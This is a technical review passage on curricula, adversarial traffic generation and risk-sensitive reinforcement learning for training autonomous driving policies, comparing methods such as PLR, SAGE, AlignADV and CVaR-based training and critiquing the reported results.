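In *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving*, Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues (2024) describe their work as the first use of unsupervised environment design for autonomous driving. They wrote a template for a city intersection in Scenic, a language for specifying traffic scenes, and ran it in the CARLA simulator. The teacher sets the driver's route (straight, left or right), the number of other vehicles and their target speed, and whether those vehicles keep safe distances and obey traffic lights. The method resembles REPAIRED, but MaxMC replaces the antagonist and a general-purpose optimizer adjusts the teacher.

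Over 150,000 training steps, the teacher moved toward easier scenes, with more straight crossings and fewer, safer vehicles. Brunnbauer and colleagues interpret this as adaptation to a beginner. But the MaxMC estimator alone could have produced the same shift. The driver receives reward continuously for progress and speed, and an untrained value network may predict returns near zero. MaxMC would then roughly equal the highest recorded return, which is larger in easy scenes. On 12 held-out scenarios, drivers trained with this method or with PLR lost less performance late in training than drivers trained on random scenes, but early results were similar for all three. The experiment used three random seeds.

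*Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) applies ACCEL to intersections without traffic lights, also in CARLA. It represents a scene as a graph whose nodes are positions along the road. Each node can hold the driver, another road user, an obstacle or nothing, and edges show how the positions connect. The teacher edits a scene by changing the driver's destination, altering a vehicle's type or speed, or adding or removing a road user. It uses PVL to choose which scenes stay in the buffer. The driver takes camera images as input.

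On unfamiliar intersections, the results were:

| Traffic density | Success, fixed scenes | Success, random scenes | Success, curriculum | Speed, random scenes | Speed, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 71% | 80% | 2.18 m/s | 2.34 m/s |
| 0.75 | 31% | 55% | 68% | 2.12 m/s | 2.33 m/s |
| 1.0 | 16% | 35% | 56% | 1.95 m/s | 2.27 m/s |

The curriculum drivers were faster and crashed less often than those trained on random scenes, so their safety did not come from hesitating. They also needed less training. At density 0.75, they succeeded in 58% of episodes after one million updates, while the others reached 55% after two million. But the success rates are reported without a spread across training runs, and no score other than PVL was tested. The results show that this curriculum beat random selection, but they do not establish whether PVL tracked regret.

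Both CARLA studies mainly change the layout of a scene and the settings of scripted traffic. *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticizes existing scenario-design methods for neglecting how other vehicles react.

### Seven ways to rank recorded scenes

*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison. The researchers used PLR to select recorded Waymo scenes in GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of scenes at once. One policy controlled all vehicles, earning 1 for reaching a goal and losing 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. They tested seven scores, or *utilities*, and trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 scenes.

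No utility performed best at every scale. Most worked well with 1,000 scenes, where PLR reached a 99% success rate on test scenes a billion steps earlier than random selection, cutting training time by 77%. With 10,000 scenes, MaxMC and a measure of how far the policy's actions differed from the recorded ones each reached 99% with over 55% fewer interactions. With 80,000 scenes, learnability did best and improved sample efficiency by 72%, although simply favouring crowded scenes did as well. The 80,000-scene results come from two training runs.

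MaxMC was the most reliable of the three regret estimates in the GPUDrive study, which measured how quickly training succeeds. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rutherford and colleagues, who checked whether the score singles out useful scenarios. GPUDrive's rewards are also rare events, which suits MaxMC better than a reward for every metre.

The 99% success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the test recordings are so short that goals lie only about one second of driving ahead. Episodes also continue after a collision, so a vehicle can crash and still count as successful. Koprulu and colleagues tested a stricter form of learnability that counts only safe arrivals, but with 1,000 scenes it was the slowest of the PLR variants.

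Their version of learnability, p(1 − p), takes p to be the share of vehicles in an episode that reach their goals. If one vehicle out of two fails, learnability is 0.25, and if one out of 20 fails, it is 0.0475. The score therefore favored scenes with few vehicles. It also gives 0.25 to a scene in which one vehicle always succeeds and the other always fails, although neither outcome is uncertain. Rutherford and colleagues avoid this by computing p(1 − p) for each agent separately and adding up the results.

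The results also depended on how strongly PLR favours high-scoring scenes. It ranks the scenes by score and draws each with a weight of rank^(−1/β). At β = 1, the top scene has ten times the weight of the tenth, and at β = 4 only 1.8 times. Earlier work mostly used β values up to 1, but Koprulu and colleagues got better results with 2 or 4. Each update changes the behaviour of every vehicle, so scores go out of date quickly, and strongly favouring the top-ranked scenes would rely on them too much.

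Faster learning did not produce more human-like driving. With 1,000 training scenes, the policy trained on randomly selected scenes scored 0.689 for realism, compared with 0.657 for MaxMC and 0.628 for learnability, the lowest of all. The utilities affect which scenes the policy practises, and its reward does not measure realism.

### A teacher that has to solve its own scenarios

PLR can only choose among existing scenes. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, instead train a teacher that steers some of the cars, as the adversaries in earlier sections do, but penalize it for attacks it cannot survive itself. Each training scene runs twice. In one run, the teacher controls the attacking cars and the driver controls the rest. In the other, the teacher controls every car. Its reward is

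$$C_{\text{driver}}-C_{\text{teacher}}+\beta\,(L_1+L_2)$$

C_driver is the number of the driver's cars that collide in the first run, and C_teacher is the number of all cars that collide in the second. L₁ and L₂ measure how likely each run would be in recorded traffic, and β is the weight on realism. (The paper's printed definition of L has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake, since it would reward unrealistic driving.)

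Consider a case with one attacking car and one driver's car, ignoring realism. The teacher's reward is 1 − 0 = 1 for an attack that only the driver fails to survive and 0 for a harmless one. An unavoidable crash gives 1 − 2 = −1, because both cars count in the second run. The calculation is close to PAIRED's, except that the teacher acts as its own antagonist and collisions replace returns.

The teacher could cheat, however, by attacking aggressively when the driver is in the other car but giving way when it controls both. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues prevent this in two ways. They replay the attacking cars' actions from one run in the other, so that both face the same attack. They also split the teacher into an adversary and a demonstrator, which has the same network architecture as the driver and receives no information about which car the adversary is targeting. This makes the demonstrator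 a fairer benchmark than AlignADV's expert, which is given every other car's future path. But solvability is still only a term in the reward, so the teacher can produce an unsolvable scene, although doing so lowers its reward.

The paper proves that at equilibrium, the driver fails a realistic, solvable scenario only if every solution is much less likely in recorded traffic than the failure. With β = 0.5, for example, every solution must be at least e² (about 7.4) times less likely. The proof assumes the driver can copy anything the teacher does, which would be false if a solution depended on secret coordination.

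Removing the safeguards shows what they contribute. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues trained on highway recordings and also tested on over 100 hand-designed dangerous scenes:

| Training | Collisions, dangerous scenes | Collisions, ordinary highway |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.78% | 0.00% |
| Without the solvability term | 2.14% | 1.75% |
| Without replay or the split teacher | 1.3% | 0.29% |

Without the solvability term, drivers became overly cautious. They avoided more crashes in the dangerous scenes but crashed more in ordinary traffic, where they made extreme and unnecessary evasive manoeuvres. This is more direct evidence than AlignADV's that training on unsolvable scenarios worsens normal driving, although the symptom here was swerving rather than waiting. A test of only dangerous scenes would have ranked the full method last of the three.

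The researchers then used the finished teacher to create training scenes for two other driving systems that use simulated laser scans. After this training, the system that represents other road users as boxes reached its goal in 92.6% of the dangerous scenes, compared with 83.1% when trained on scenes from a conventional adversarial method. On ordinary highways, it covered almost exactly the same distance as an expert planner.

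The system that represents traffic as a map of occupied space had a collision rate of zero in the dangerous scenes, compared with 50.9% after conventional adversarial training. But on ordinary highways, it covered 38% less distance than the expert, while the same system trained on ordinary recordings covered only 5% less. Training it directly on the hand-designed dangerous scenes made it about as slow, so unavoidable attacks from the teacher are probably not the cause. Some driving systems may become too cautious even when the dangers they train on are avoidable.

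## Scheduling how strong and how frequent the adversary is

Even avoidable attacks can harm a driver's training if they come too early or too often. Engineers can prevent this by adjusting three things. *Strength* is how much harm each attack does to the current driver. *Share* is the fraction of training episodes that contain an attack. *Replay* is the choice of which stored scenarios the driver trains on again. Most curricula change two or three of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

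The effect of the adversary's strength also depends on the share of episodes that contain an attack. In the earlier left turn with a waiting line and a crash penalty of 100, the driver does better by never crossing once unavoidable crashes exceed 23% of all episodes. That threshold is reached when about half of the attacks are unavoidable if 45% of episodes contain an attack, but when only about a quarter are if 90% do. A generator that does no harm early in training may therefore make the driver timid later, just because its attacks have become more common.

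### Strength

A weak attack teaches the driver little because the driver can already handle it. A very strong attack may be avoidable in principle but allow so few successful responses that a beginner almost never finds one. The right strength therefore depends on the driver's skill and changes during training.

ADV-0 controls the adversary's strength partly through the temperature τ in its sampling weights, exp(−Ĵ/τ), where Ĵ is the driver's estimated return. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares temperatures near zero, at 0.1 and at 5.0, and the driver performs best at 0.1. Near zero, it does worse probably because it always meets the candidate with the lowest estimated return, and such attacks overwhelm it early in training. At 5.0, sampling approaches domain randomization, and the traffic no longer reliably exposes the driver's weaknesses.

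These results are hard to explain if the returns were unscaled. As the earlier calculation showed, a temperature of 0.1 would then nearly always select the worst candidate. A temperature of 5.0 would be far from random, since a candidate that lowered the driver's return by 25 points more than another would be e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to be selected. The results make more sense if the method first rescales the returns to run from 0 to 1. At 5.0, the worst candidate would then be only 1.2 times as likely to be selected as the best. At 0.1, it would be about 22,000 times as likely, but if two candidates differed by only a tenth of the range, the worse one would be less than three times as likely as the other. Another team would need to know the scale before reusing the value 0.1.

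The sweep compares only fixed temperatures, so it does not test whether starting with a high temperature and lowering it later would work better. That schedule seems worth trying if strong attacks are harmful mainly early in training.

SAGE, the method in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, does change strength during training. It fine-tunes two copies of DenseTNT, the motion predictor that CAT and ADV-0 also use. One copy learns to prefer dangerous trajectories, with a weight of 0.9 on danger and 0.1 on realism, and the other learns with the weights reversed. Both learn to prefer any trajectory that obeys the map over any that does not. SAGE then mixes the parameters of the two networks:

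$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{realistic}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{dangerous}}$$

Moving λ from 0 to 1 makes the traffic gradually more aggressive without retraining. Averaging the two networks' parameters works because both started from the same network and have not moved far from it. Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would normally produce a network that doesn't work.

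The same adversary setting can be much more dangerous to one driver than to another. With the weight on danger at 0, 0.5 and 1, SAGE's attacks hit a car that repeated its recorded path in 16%, 50% and 76% of scenes, but hit a driver trained by reinforcement learning in ordinary traffic in only 11%, 14% and 28%. SAGE's curriculum raises the weight from 0.5 to 1 during training, which would roughly double successful attacks on the trained driver, though the rise would be smaller if that driver kept learning.

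### Share

If too few episodes contain an attack, the driver gets few dangerous samples to learn from, as it would with recorded traffic. If too many do, it may forget how to drive in ordinary traffic or learn to expect an attack from every car.

SAGE decides after each episode whether the next one will contain an attack. The probability of an attack starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.9 halfway through training, according to the paper's text, although the printed formula spreads the rise over the whole run. This schedule is meant to let the driver learn ordinary driving first and to keep it from forgetting.

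To check for forgetting, the researchers tested the finished drivers on log replay:

| Training traffic | Crash rate | Route completion | Average speed, compared with replay-trained drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE with its curriculum | 16% ± 5 | 77% ± 2 | 3% faster |
| CAT's attacks | 18% ± 5 | 67% ± 2 | 20% slower |
| Log replay | 23% ± 2 | 72% ± 4 | – |
| Rule-based attacks | 13% ± 0 | 63% ± 4 | 34% slower |

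Drivers trained with SAGE got further and crashed less than drivers trained only on log replay, so they had not lost their ordinary driving skills. Drivers trained against the rule-based attacker, which bends another car's path toward the driver's own, crashed the least. But they were also the slowest and completed the least of their routes, which suggests excessive caution. CAT's drivers were slower than replay-trained drivers and completed less of their routes. In AlignADV's comparison, however, CAT's drivers completed slightly more, so the evidence on whether CAT makes drivers too cautious is mixed.

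*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation* attributes the result to the curriculum, but its ablations test the preference learning and the map constraint, not the schedule. SAGE's attacks were also more realistic than CAT's, which alone could explain the better driving. A more direct test would compare two SAGE-trained drivers, one with the rising share and one with a constant share.

AlignADV uses a similar schedule. At training step t out of a maximum T, the probability of generating a new attack is

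$$1-\max\!\left(\rho_{\min},\;1-\kappa\,\frac{t}{T}\,(1-\rho_{\min})\right)$$

With the published settings of ρ_min = 0.1, κ = 2 and T = 1,000,000, the probability is the smaller of 0.9 and 1.8t/T. It rises from 0 at the start to 45% at 250,000 steps and 90% at 500,000 steps, then stays at 90%.

The share of adversarial episodes is higher than the share with a new attack. AlignADV stores each attack it generates, up to five for each recorded scene, and discards the oldest when it needs room. In an episode without a new attack, the driver trains on a stored scene, which may be an old attack.

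A rough calculation gives the size of the difference. If every episode lasts nine seconds at ten steps a second, the first 250,000 steps contain about 2,800 episodes. The probability of a new attack averages 22.5% over these steps, so the library adds about 620 attacks to its 382 recorded scenes. If AlignADV drew evenly from the library, 62% of the episodes without a new attack would contain an old one. The adversarial share at 250,000 steps would then be 45% + 0.55 × 62%, or about 79%. In the second half of training, with a nearly full library, it would be about 98%, with one ordinary scene in every 60 episodes. The actual share is probably higher, because AlignADV draws scenes that the driver is likely to fail more often than others.

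AlignADV's drivers still crashed less in normal traffic than the study's drivers trained only on log replay. The high share of attacked episodes may do little harm because only one car attacks in each episode and the others follow their recorded paths, so the episode still contains much ordinary driving.

CurricuVLM, a 2026 method by Sheng and colleagues that uses vision-language models, also makes adversarial scenarios more frequent in later training phases, according to *From Attacks to Curricula*. A rising share is thus a common choice, but the comparisons described here do not vary the share alone while holding compute fixed. That experiment would need the same generator, scene-selection rule and computing budget in every run, with constant shares of, say, 0%, 30%, 60% and 90%. It should also compare a rising schedule with a constant share that has the same average, to separate the effect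 of timing from the effect of amount. The computing budget should include the time spent generating attacks, not just the number of driving steps.

### Predicting which scenes the driver will fail

Replaying scenes without regard to difficulty uses much of the training time on scenes the driver has already mastered, while replaying failures too often may limit the driver to a narrow set of scenes, some of them impossible to solve. Outdated difficulty estimates make both problems harder to avoid.

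In AlignADV, the library can hold 382 recorded scenes and 1,910 attacks. With even selection, a driver would return to a given scene only about once every 200,000 steps, so its last result there could come from a much less skilled version of itself. Simulating every scene again whenever the driver changes would be expensive. AlignADV instead trains a network to predict the driver's chance of success from three kinds of information:

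- A *behavioural fingerprint* describes the driver in general. It lists the steering and acceleration that the driver would choose in 149 fixed situations, some typical and some close to a collision, for a total of 298 numbers.
- Twenty moments from an earlier drive through the scene describe its particular difficulty. They include the start and the moments closest to a collision. The current driver supplies the action it would take at each.
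- Value networks estimate the return from each of those actions. Two belong to the driver itself, and four belong to two expert policies trained in advance, because a beginner's own estimates tend to be too optimistic.

The predictor learns from simulations of drivers saved at different stages of training. Each training example pairs an earlier drive by one saved driver with a label recording whether the next saved driver succeeded. The predictor then stays fixed and re-evaluates the whole scene library every 25,000 steps. Each scene gets a sampling weight of 1 − p, where p is the driver's predicted chance of success in that scene.

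Given one case in which the driver succeeds and one in which it fails, the predictor ranks them correctly 79% of the time. Of the tenth of cases that it rates most likely to fail, 88.5% do fail. A simple rule based on the most pessimistic value estimate scores 67% and 79.6% on the same two measures. Surprisingly, removing the fingerprint lowers the predictor's figures only to 78% and 87.4%, while removing summary statistics of the value estimates lowers them to 75% and 83.6%.

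To see whether prediction helps, the researchers trained drivers on AlignADV's solvable attacks with four ways of choosing scenes. Static sampling ranks scenes once, using measures of complexity and risk, and history-based sampling uses the driver's past results. "Steps saved" is the reduction in training steps needed to bring the crash rate below 16% in normal traffic, or 36% under attack, compared with CAT:

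| Choice of scenes | Crash rate, normal traffic | Steps saved, normal traffic | Crash rate, under attack | Steps saved, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 27.1% | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 5.8% |
| Static | 14.70% ± 2.32 | 7.7% | 35.50% ± 4.37 | 0.0% |
| History-based | 14.85% ± 1.07 | 3.9% | 34.97% ± 1.85 | 17.4% |
| Predictive | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 40.6% | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 30.9% |

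Predictive sampling did best in every column, but much of the headline 40.6% reduction in steps came from using solvable attacks. Compared with random selection from the same attacks, prediction cut the steps by 19% in normal traffic and 27% under attack. It also lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by three percentage points, or about three of the 98 test scenes. Under attack, it lowered the crash rate by 1.9 points, which is less than the spread of the predictive results.

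Static and history-based sampling did no better than random selection in normal traffic. They seem to reach the threshold much more slowly than random selection, but all three methods finish just below the threshold, so small fluctuations in the crash rate could account for much of the difference.

The step count also excludes the computation needed to build the predictor. A separate test of the fingerprint used the average success rates of 146 saved drivers. Running that many drivers once through the 382 training scenes would take about five million steps, while the predictor saves fewer than 400,000 steps per training run. It may therefore save computation only if engineers can reuse it for many runs.

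### Why failure weights need a filter

A weight of 1 − p is highest for scenes in which the driver has no chance of success. The three junctions from the discussion of regret, with success rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.96, would get weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.04. The driver would spend 54% of its episodes at the blocked junction, where it can learn nothing. Weighting by learnability, p(1 − p), would never select that junction and would give the busy junction 81% of the episodes.

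AlignADV can use 1 − p because it retrains its generator to avoid unsolvable attacks. Suppose the driver succeeds in 70% of solvable scenes. If 4% of scenes are unsolvable, as among AlignADV's original candidates, they make up about 12% of the training episodes. If 0.13% are unsolvable, as after retraining, they make up 0.4%. All four sampling methods in the table used the retrained generator, so the experiment does not show how much worse predictive sampling would perform without the retraining.

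An earlier method used almost the same weighting for a large library of stored highway scenarios. Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula*, call it CLIC. Each iteration has three stages:

1. The current driver attempts a random sample of scenarios, and CLIC records which ones end in an accident.
2. A small network learns from these results to predict accidents and estimates the chance of one in every stored scenario.
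3. CLIC draws training scenarios in proportion to those chances, and the driver trains on them.

CLIC's predictor needs no fingerprint because it is trained anew in every iteration on the current driver's results. This requires some extra simulation each time, but keeps the predictor up to date as the driver changes. AlignADV's predictor stays fixed, and *From Attacks to Curricula* suggests updating it during training as future work.

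The weighting also adjusts the share of hard scenarios without a fixed schedule. Suppose a library contains 1,000 easy scenarios with a 2% chance of an accident and 100 hard ones with an 80% chance. Each group's total weight is its size times its accident chance, which gives 20 for the easy scenarios and 80 for the hard ones, so 80% of the training scenarios are hard. Once the driver's accident rate in the hard scenarios falls to 20%, the two totals are equal and only half of the training scenarios are hard. The easy scenarios never disappear, which helps prevent forgetting. But if the hard scenarios were unavoidable crashes, the driver would never improve on them, and they would keep their large share for the rest of training.

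Niu and colleagues report that a driver trained with CLIC handled risky scenarios better than drivers trained with other curricula, with little loss in easier ones. Their scenarios cover only driving straight along a highway, among cars that replay stored movements and cannot react to the driver.

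## Risk-sensitive and distributionally robust training as alternatives

All the curricula above need a source of dangerous traffic. Another approach keeps the traffic the same and changes the driver's objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return, which a rare crash barely affects. *Risk-sensitive* training gives bad outcomes more weight. *Distributionally robust* training prepares the driver for conditions somewhat worse than those it practises in. Both are mathematically closely related to minimax training.

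### From the average to the worst case

In the earlier left turn with three outcomes, the driver's return was 50 with probability 0.90, 20 with probability 0.09 and 0 with probability 0.01. Four objectives give this same driver very different scores:

| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| Average return | 46.8 |
| KL-penalized robust value, temperature 10 | 35.7 |
| CVaR over the worst 10% | 18 |
| Worst case | 0 |

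*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction β of outcomes. Here the worst 10% consists of the crash and the cases in which the oncoming car speeds up, so CVaR is (0.01 × 0 + 0.09 × 20)/0.10 = 18. CVaR equals the ordinary average at β = 1 and approaches the worst case as β shrinks. The KL-penalized value also moves from the average toward the worst case as its temperature falls, from 46.3 at temperature 100 to 4.6 at temperature 1, so the order of the two middle rows depends on β and the temperature. For example, CVaR over the worst 25% is 37.2.

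Stachowicz and Levine (2024) prefer CVaR to the worst case in *RACER*, their study of fast off-road driving, because the worst case depends on a single outcome, however unlikely, and can be extremely noisy.

### Reweighting as a restricted adversary

Distributional robustness starts from a reference distribution P, such as the returns the driver gets in ordinary traffic, and a set 𝒰(P) of distributions near it. The driver maximizes

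$$\min_{Q\in\,\mathcal{U}(P)}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}[Z]$$

where Z is the return. One common choice of 𝒰 admits every Q whose KL divergence from P stays below a limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty gives

$$\min_{Q}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{Q}[Z]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big)=-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{-Z/\tau}\big]$$

This is the objective of ADV-0's reweighted-prior adversary with the sign reversed, which is why the adversary's best score at temperature 10 was −35.7.

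CVaR is also a game against an adversary. This adversary may make any outcome up to 1/β times as likely as it was:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z)=\min_{q}\sum_i q_i z_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{\beta},\;\;\sum_i q_i=1$$

The adversary does the most harm by raising the probability of the worst outcome to its cap, then that of the next worst, until the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.1, the probability of the crash rises from 0.01 to 0.10 and that of the speeding car from 0.09 to 0.90, leaving zero for the normal approach. The driver's average is then 0.90 × 20 = 18, which equals the CVaR.

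The difference in severity between the two adversaries is smaller than the gap between 35.7 and 18, because the first number includes a penalty of 16.3. Without it, the driver averages 19.4 against the KL adversary. The KL adversary does harm by making the crash 35 times as likely, while the CVaR adversary can make it at most ten times as likely and does most of its harm by eliminating the good outcomes.

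Minimax training therefore differs from these objectives in how much freedom the adversary has. With CVaR, the adversary's best response can also be computed exactly by sorting the outcomes and averaging the worst, so training needs no second network and no alternating updates that could cycle.

### What reweighting cannot find

An adversary that only multiplies the probabilities of events cannot produce an event with probability zero. If the other cars follow IDM, which steers only to stay in lane, no oncoming car ever cuts the corner, so training with CVaR at any level does not prepare the driver for one that does. ADV-0's adversary has the same limit in principle, but its traffic prior covers a wider range of manoeuvres.

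How often the driver meets danger probably matters more in practice than how heavily training weights each crash. CVaR changes how much a crash counts, but not how often crashes happen. If 1% of episodes end in a crash, 37% of batches of 100 episodes contain none. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a reason to add an adversary, since ordinary sampling may never produce the rare failures needed to estimate risk. CVaR makes the shortage worse because its objective depends on the small share of episodes with bad outcomes.

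An advantage of the restriction is that every outcome comes from ordinary traffic, so the driver never trains against a car that behaves in ways no human would. Unavoidable crashes can receive at most 1/β times their natural weight, whereas an unrestricted adversary could cause them in every episode.

### Learning a distribution of returns

To maximize CVaR, the driver needs a value network that predicts the whole distribution of remaining returns for each action, not just their average. *Distributional reinforcement learning* trains such a network.

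One version divides the range of returns into bins and predicts a probability for each. Stachowicz and Levine compute CVaR by adding up the probabilities from the lowest bin, capping the running total at β and dividing by β. Suppose the bins are at 0, 20 and 50, with running totals of 0.01, 0.10 and 1.00. With β = 0.1, capping and dividing gives 0.1, 1 and 1. The differences between successive totals are 0.1, 0.9 and 0, the same probabilities the restricted adversary chose.

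The other version predicts quantiles. The 5% quantile, for example, is the return that the driver falls below 5% of the time. Each update compares the prediction with a target, which is the latest reward plus the discounted prediction for the next step. A target below the predicted 5% quantile lowers the prediction with a weight of 0.95, and a target above it raises the prediction with a weight of 0.05. These effects balance when 5% of targets lie below the prediction. CVaR is then the average of the lowest quantiles. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 quantiles and β = 0.25, so it averages the lowest eight.

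A quantile network can miss the rare events that CVaR should capture. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at the 1.6% point of the distribution, so the left-turn crash, with a probability of 1%, falls below it. Even if the network estimated every quantile perfectly, it would give a CVaR of 38.75 instead of the true 37.2, and the estimate would not change if the crash penalty were a thousand points larger. The crash affects the estimate only later in the drive, when it has become more likely and the driver has less time to prevent it.

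Networks can also be wrong because they were trained on too little data. The usual remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions tend to differ in unfamiliar situations. Suppose one of five networks predicts a 50% chance that an action ends in a rollover and the other four predict no chance. Pooling the predictions gives a 10% chance, so the worst 10% of outcomes are all rollovers. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the CVaR of the pooled prediction is never higher than the average of the networks' separate CVaRs. Li and colleagues use the average, which is the milder option.

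Applying CVaR at every step creates a further difficulty known as *time inconsistency*. In an invented example, 10% of trips end at a roadblock with a return of 0. On the rest, the driver reaches a junction where waiting gives 20, while going gives 50 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Over the worst 20% of whole trips, waiting has an average return of 10 and going has an average of 2.5. Once the driver has reached the junction, the roadblock is no longer possible, and the averages over the worst 20% of outcomes become 20 for waiting and 25 for going. Waiting is therefore the best plan for the whole trip, but a driver that recalculates at the junction would choose to go. Practical methods maximize the CVaR of the remaining return from each state despite this inconsistency.

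### How much caution CVaR adds

The earlier example of a left turn with a waiting line shows how β affects caution. Crossing had a better average outcome than waiting as long as the share of doomed episodes stayed below 30/(30 + C), where C was the crash penalty. CVaR multiplies the crash probability by up to 1/β, which lowers this limit to β × 30/(30 + C). With a penalty of 100, the limit falls from 23% to 5.8% at β = 0.25 and 2.3% at β = 0.1.

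A driver that maximized the average would have the same limits if the crash penalty were 490 or 1,270. In a choice this simple, a larger penalty could do everything CVaR does. Stachowicz and Levine accept that a larger penalty can produce caution about randomness in the environment, but they argue that caution about the network's epistemic uncertainty requires a risk measure applied to the predicted distribution.

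Their experiments also show that risk aversion need not make a vehicle slow. On a tenth-scale car learning to drive outdoors, their method had two failures during training, against four for a standard algorithm, and reached 3.32 metres per second instead of 2.92. In simulation on flat ground, it averaged 69 rollovers over five runs instead of 287, again with a higher final speed. Part of the improvement came from a speed limit that the method gradually relaxed. Performance dropped sharply when the objective covered only the worst 5% of outcomes or less. None of these tests included other traffic.

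### Results at simulated intersections

Two studies by overlapping teams tested CVaR at a four-way intersection without traffic lights. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, ran 200 test episodes each for left turns, right turns and driving straight. Li and colleagues (2026) added a test of left turns in denser traffic. In both studies, a version of IDM controlled the other cars and made them yield according to priority, so the traffic was not adversarial.

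The full systems also include a *safety filter*, which corrects actions that would bring the car too close to another vehicle or the road edge. The filter becomes stricter when the ensemble is uncertain. The table lists failures first, then frozen episodes, in which the driver ran out of time. Failures are collisions in the 2025 study, and collisions or traffic-rule violations in the 2026 study.

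| Driver | 2025, three tasks | 2026, mixed tasks | 2026, dense left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional, maximizes the average | 14.7% / 3.0% | 14.6% / 4.6% | 21.6% / 7.1% |
| CVaR and ensemble | 10.5% / 1.2% | 10.1% / 0.1% | 15.5% / 1.2% |
| CVaR, ensemble and filter | 3.7% / 4.7% | 4.5% / 3.2% | 7.9% / 5.8% |

CVaR and the ensemble together reduced failures by about 30% in each test, and the drivers froze less often. The filter then removed about half to two-thirds of the remaining failures, but it only worked well with the uncertainty estimate. When Yu and colleagues applied it to every action regardless of uncertainty, collisions fell to 2.8%, but the drivers froze in 27.8% of episodes.

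The 2026 failure rates for the driver that maximizes the average have standard deviations of 5.3 and 8.1 percentage points, so the gains from CVaR and the ensemble are within that spread. Some rows in the 2025 results add up to more than 100%, so the categories overlap or contain an error.

Neither comparison separates the effect of CVaR from that of the ensemble. The closest test is Li and colleagues' sweep over β. At β = 1, which removes the risk aversion, violations rose. At very low values, the driver treated normal situations as dangerous and froze, as the left-turn calculation would predict. Li and colleagues chose β = 0.25 as a compromise.

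The 2026 study also tested a method that automatically adjusts a penalty for unsafe driving. Its violation rate was 12.4% and it froze in 13.1% of the mixed tasks, compared with 10.1% and 0.1% for CVaR and the ensemble. This suggests that the risk-sensitive driver's better results were not due only to a larger penalty, although the penalized method also used a different kind of value network.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) reports that drivers in the CARLA simulator collided more often when they compared actions by CVaR than by another rule, quantile dominance. The method ranks five objectives, with safety first and comfort last, and learns a return distribution for each. The driver compares actions on safety first and moves down the list when actions are nearly equal. At three traffic densities, drivers using CVaR collided in 45%, 69% and 74% of episodes.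 Drivers using quantile dominance, with otherwise the same settings, collided in 22%, 40% and 51%.

The paper presents quantile dominance as a comparison of whole distributions, but its formulas reduce to ranking actions by average return, after rescaling. The rule builds an ideal distribution from the best action at each quantile, then measures how far each action falls short of it on average. No action can exceed the ideal at any quantile, so the shortfall equals the ideal's average minus the action's average. The experiment therefore in effect compares CVaR with the average, and the average performed much better.

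One possible reason is that Abouelazm and colleagues used the same tolerance for "nearly equal" in both cases, although differences in CVaR may have a different scale. Another is that the low end of a learned distribution is unreliable.

### Checking learned risks against real outcomes

Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested the second possibility directly, using simplified Atari games instead of driving. Prasad looked for states where the learned distributions implied that one action was better in good outcomes and the other was better in bad ones. These are the only states where a risk-sensitive agent can choose differently from one that maximizes the average. Prasad then restarted the game from each state, played out both actions 2,000 times and compared the real returns with the predicted ones.

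Across 33 training runs and three algorithms, the real returns contradicted 40–95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs, depending on the game and algorithm, and confirmed none after correction for multiple tests. In some states of the game Breakout, the ball was already lost and every continuation gave the same return, yet the network predicted two wide distributions with different risks.

The audit could detect real risks. In a control task where the agent chose between a certain reward and a gamble with the same average, the audit confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs.

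Acting on the learned CVaR had mixed effects. At the states with the strongest predicted trade-offs in Breakout, it led to the truly safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% when acting on the average. In Seaquest, the figures were 34% and 63%. Training the agent to maximize CVaR did not fix the predictions. An ensemble of five networks helped somewhat, but most of its strongest predictions were still false.

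The audit may overstate the problem for driving. The games contained few real trade-offs, whereas choosing whether to go or wait at a busy junction is a real gamble, more like the control task. But the driving studies mostly judge drivers by crashes and completed routes, which don't show whether a driver has learned the true risks. It may crash less just because its predictions make it more careful everywhere.

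A driving simulator could support the same kind of audit if the traffic varies between restarts. Prasad's first attempt failed because copying the game also copied its random-number generator, so every restart produced the same future. Log replay would have the same problem because it repeats the recorded traffic in every restart.

### Combining risk aversion with an adversary

In 2019, Pan and colleagues combined the two approaches in a simulated car on a racing track. The driver controls the car for ten steps, then the adversary controls it for one. The adversary starts only after 550,000 training steps, because drivers that trained against it too early earned no reward.

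The method measures risk by disagreement among ten value estimates rather than by CVaR. The driver and the adversary choose actions by

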